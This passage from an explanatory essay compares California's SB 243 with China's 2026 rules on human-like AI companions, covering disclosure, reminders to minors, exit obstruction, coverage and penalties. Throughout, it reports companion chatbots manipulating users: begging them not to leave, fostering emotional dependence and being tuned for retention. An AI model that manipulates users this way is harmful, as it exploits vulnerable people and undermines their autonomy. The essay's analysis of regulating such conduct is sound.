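California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, came into force on 1 January 2026. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd write in *SB 243* that it applies to systems that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts some chatbots that perform only certain tasks. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) lists companies' main duties, which are to tell users that the software isn't human, publish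 a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and limit sexually explicit content for users they know to be minors. TechInformed adds that chatbots must remind children every three hours that they are talking to AI, and that people who can show that a violation injured them may sue.

SB 243, as signed, doesn't forbid manipulation. An earlier version would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The law therefore still allows a companion chatbot to beg an adult not to leave, as long as it has made clear that it is artificial, though general consumer law may apply. The law relies heavily on telling people that they are talking to a machine. In the labelling experiment with quarrels, this made people more sceptical but didn't make the advice less influential.

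China's rules on human-like AI go furthest. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the main provisions in English. Providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users how long they have been using the service. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

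One article requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from obstructing her by continuing the interaction. That would seem to rule out both "Please don't leave" and "I want to say one more thing", and unlike the European ban, the article requires no proof of harm. But it refers to requests made through on-screen controls, voice commands or keywords, so a regulator would have to decide whether Ruth's "I'm going to bed" counts as one.

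The Chinese rules' ban on inducing dependence concerns what a provider does and the damage that follows. A separate article, which the law firm City-Yuwa translates in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), concerns intent. It prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company that trains its model for retention could deny having any of these goals, so a regulator might need the kind of evidence that Chai and Meta published about how they choose replies.

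*价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), by Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, compares the draft of these rules with American state laws. In her view, the American laws let adults decide what relationships to have with AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to protect their place in society. The Chinese approach gives Ruth more protection from a manipulative companion, but it also gives the state more say over her private conversations, since the same rules ban content that goes against "socialist core values".

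It is less clear which chatbots the Chinese rules cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether the draft would apply only to companions or to virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes services such as work assistants and question answering, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. But when people in the British trial had sought companionship from AI, they had mostly used general assistants, and the same chatbot can both fix a spreadsheet and comfort someone. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) also criticises the final rules for defining terms unclearly and not specifying exactly which companies they regulate.

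The penalties are small. Fines under the rules themselves are limited to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and the maximum applies only if someone's life or health is harmed, though the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China. Providers must warn users before closing a service, but not before changing a companion's character, which is what Replika's users grieved over.
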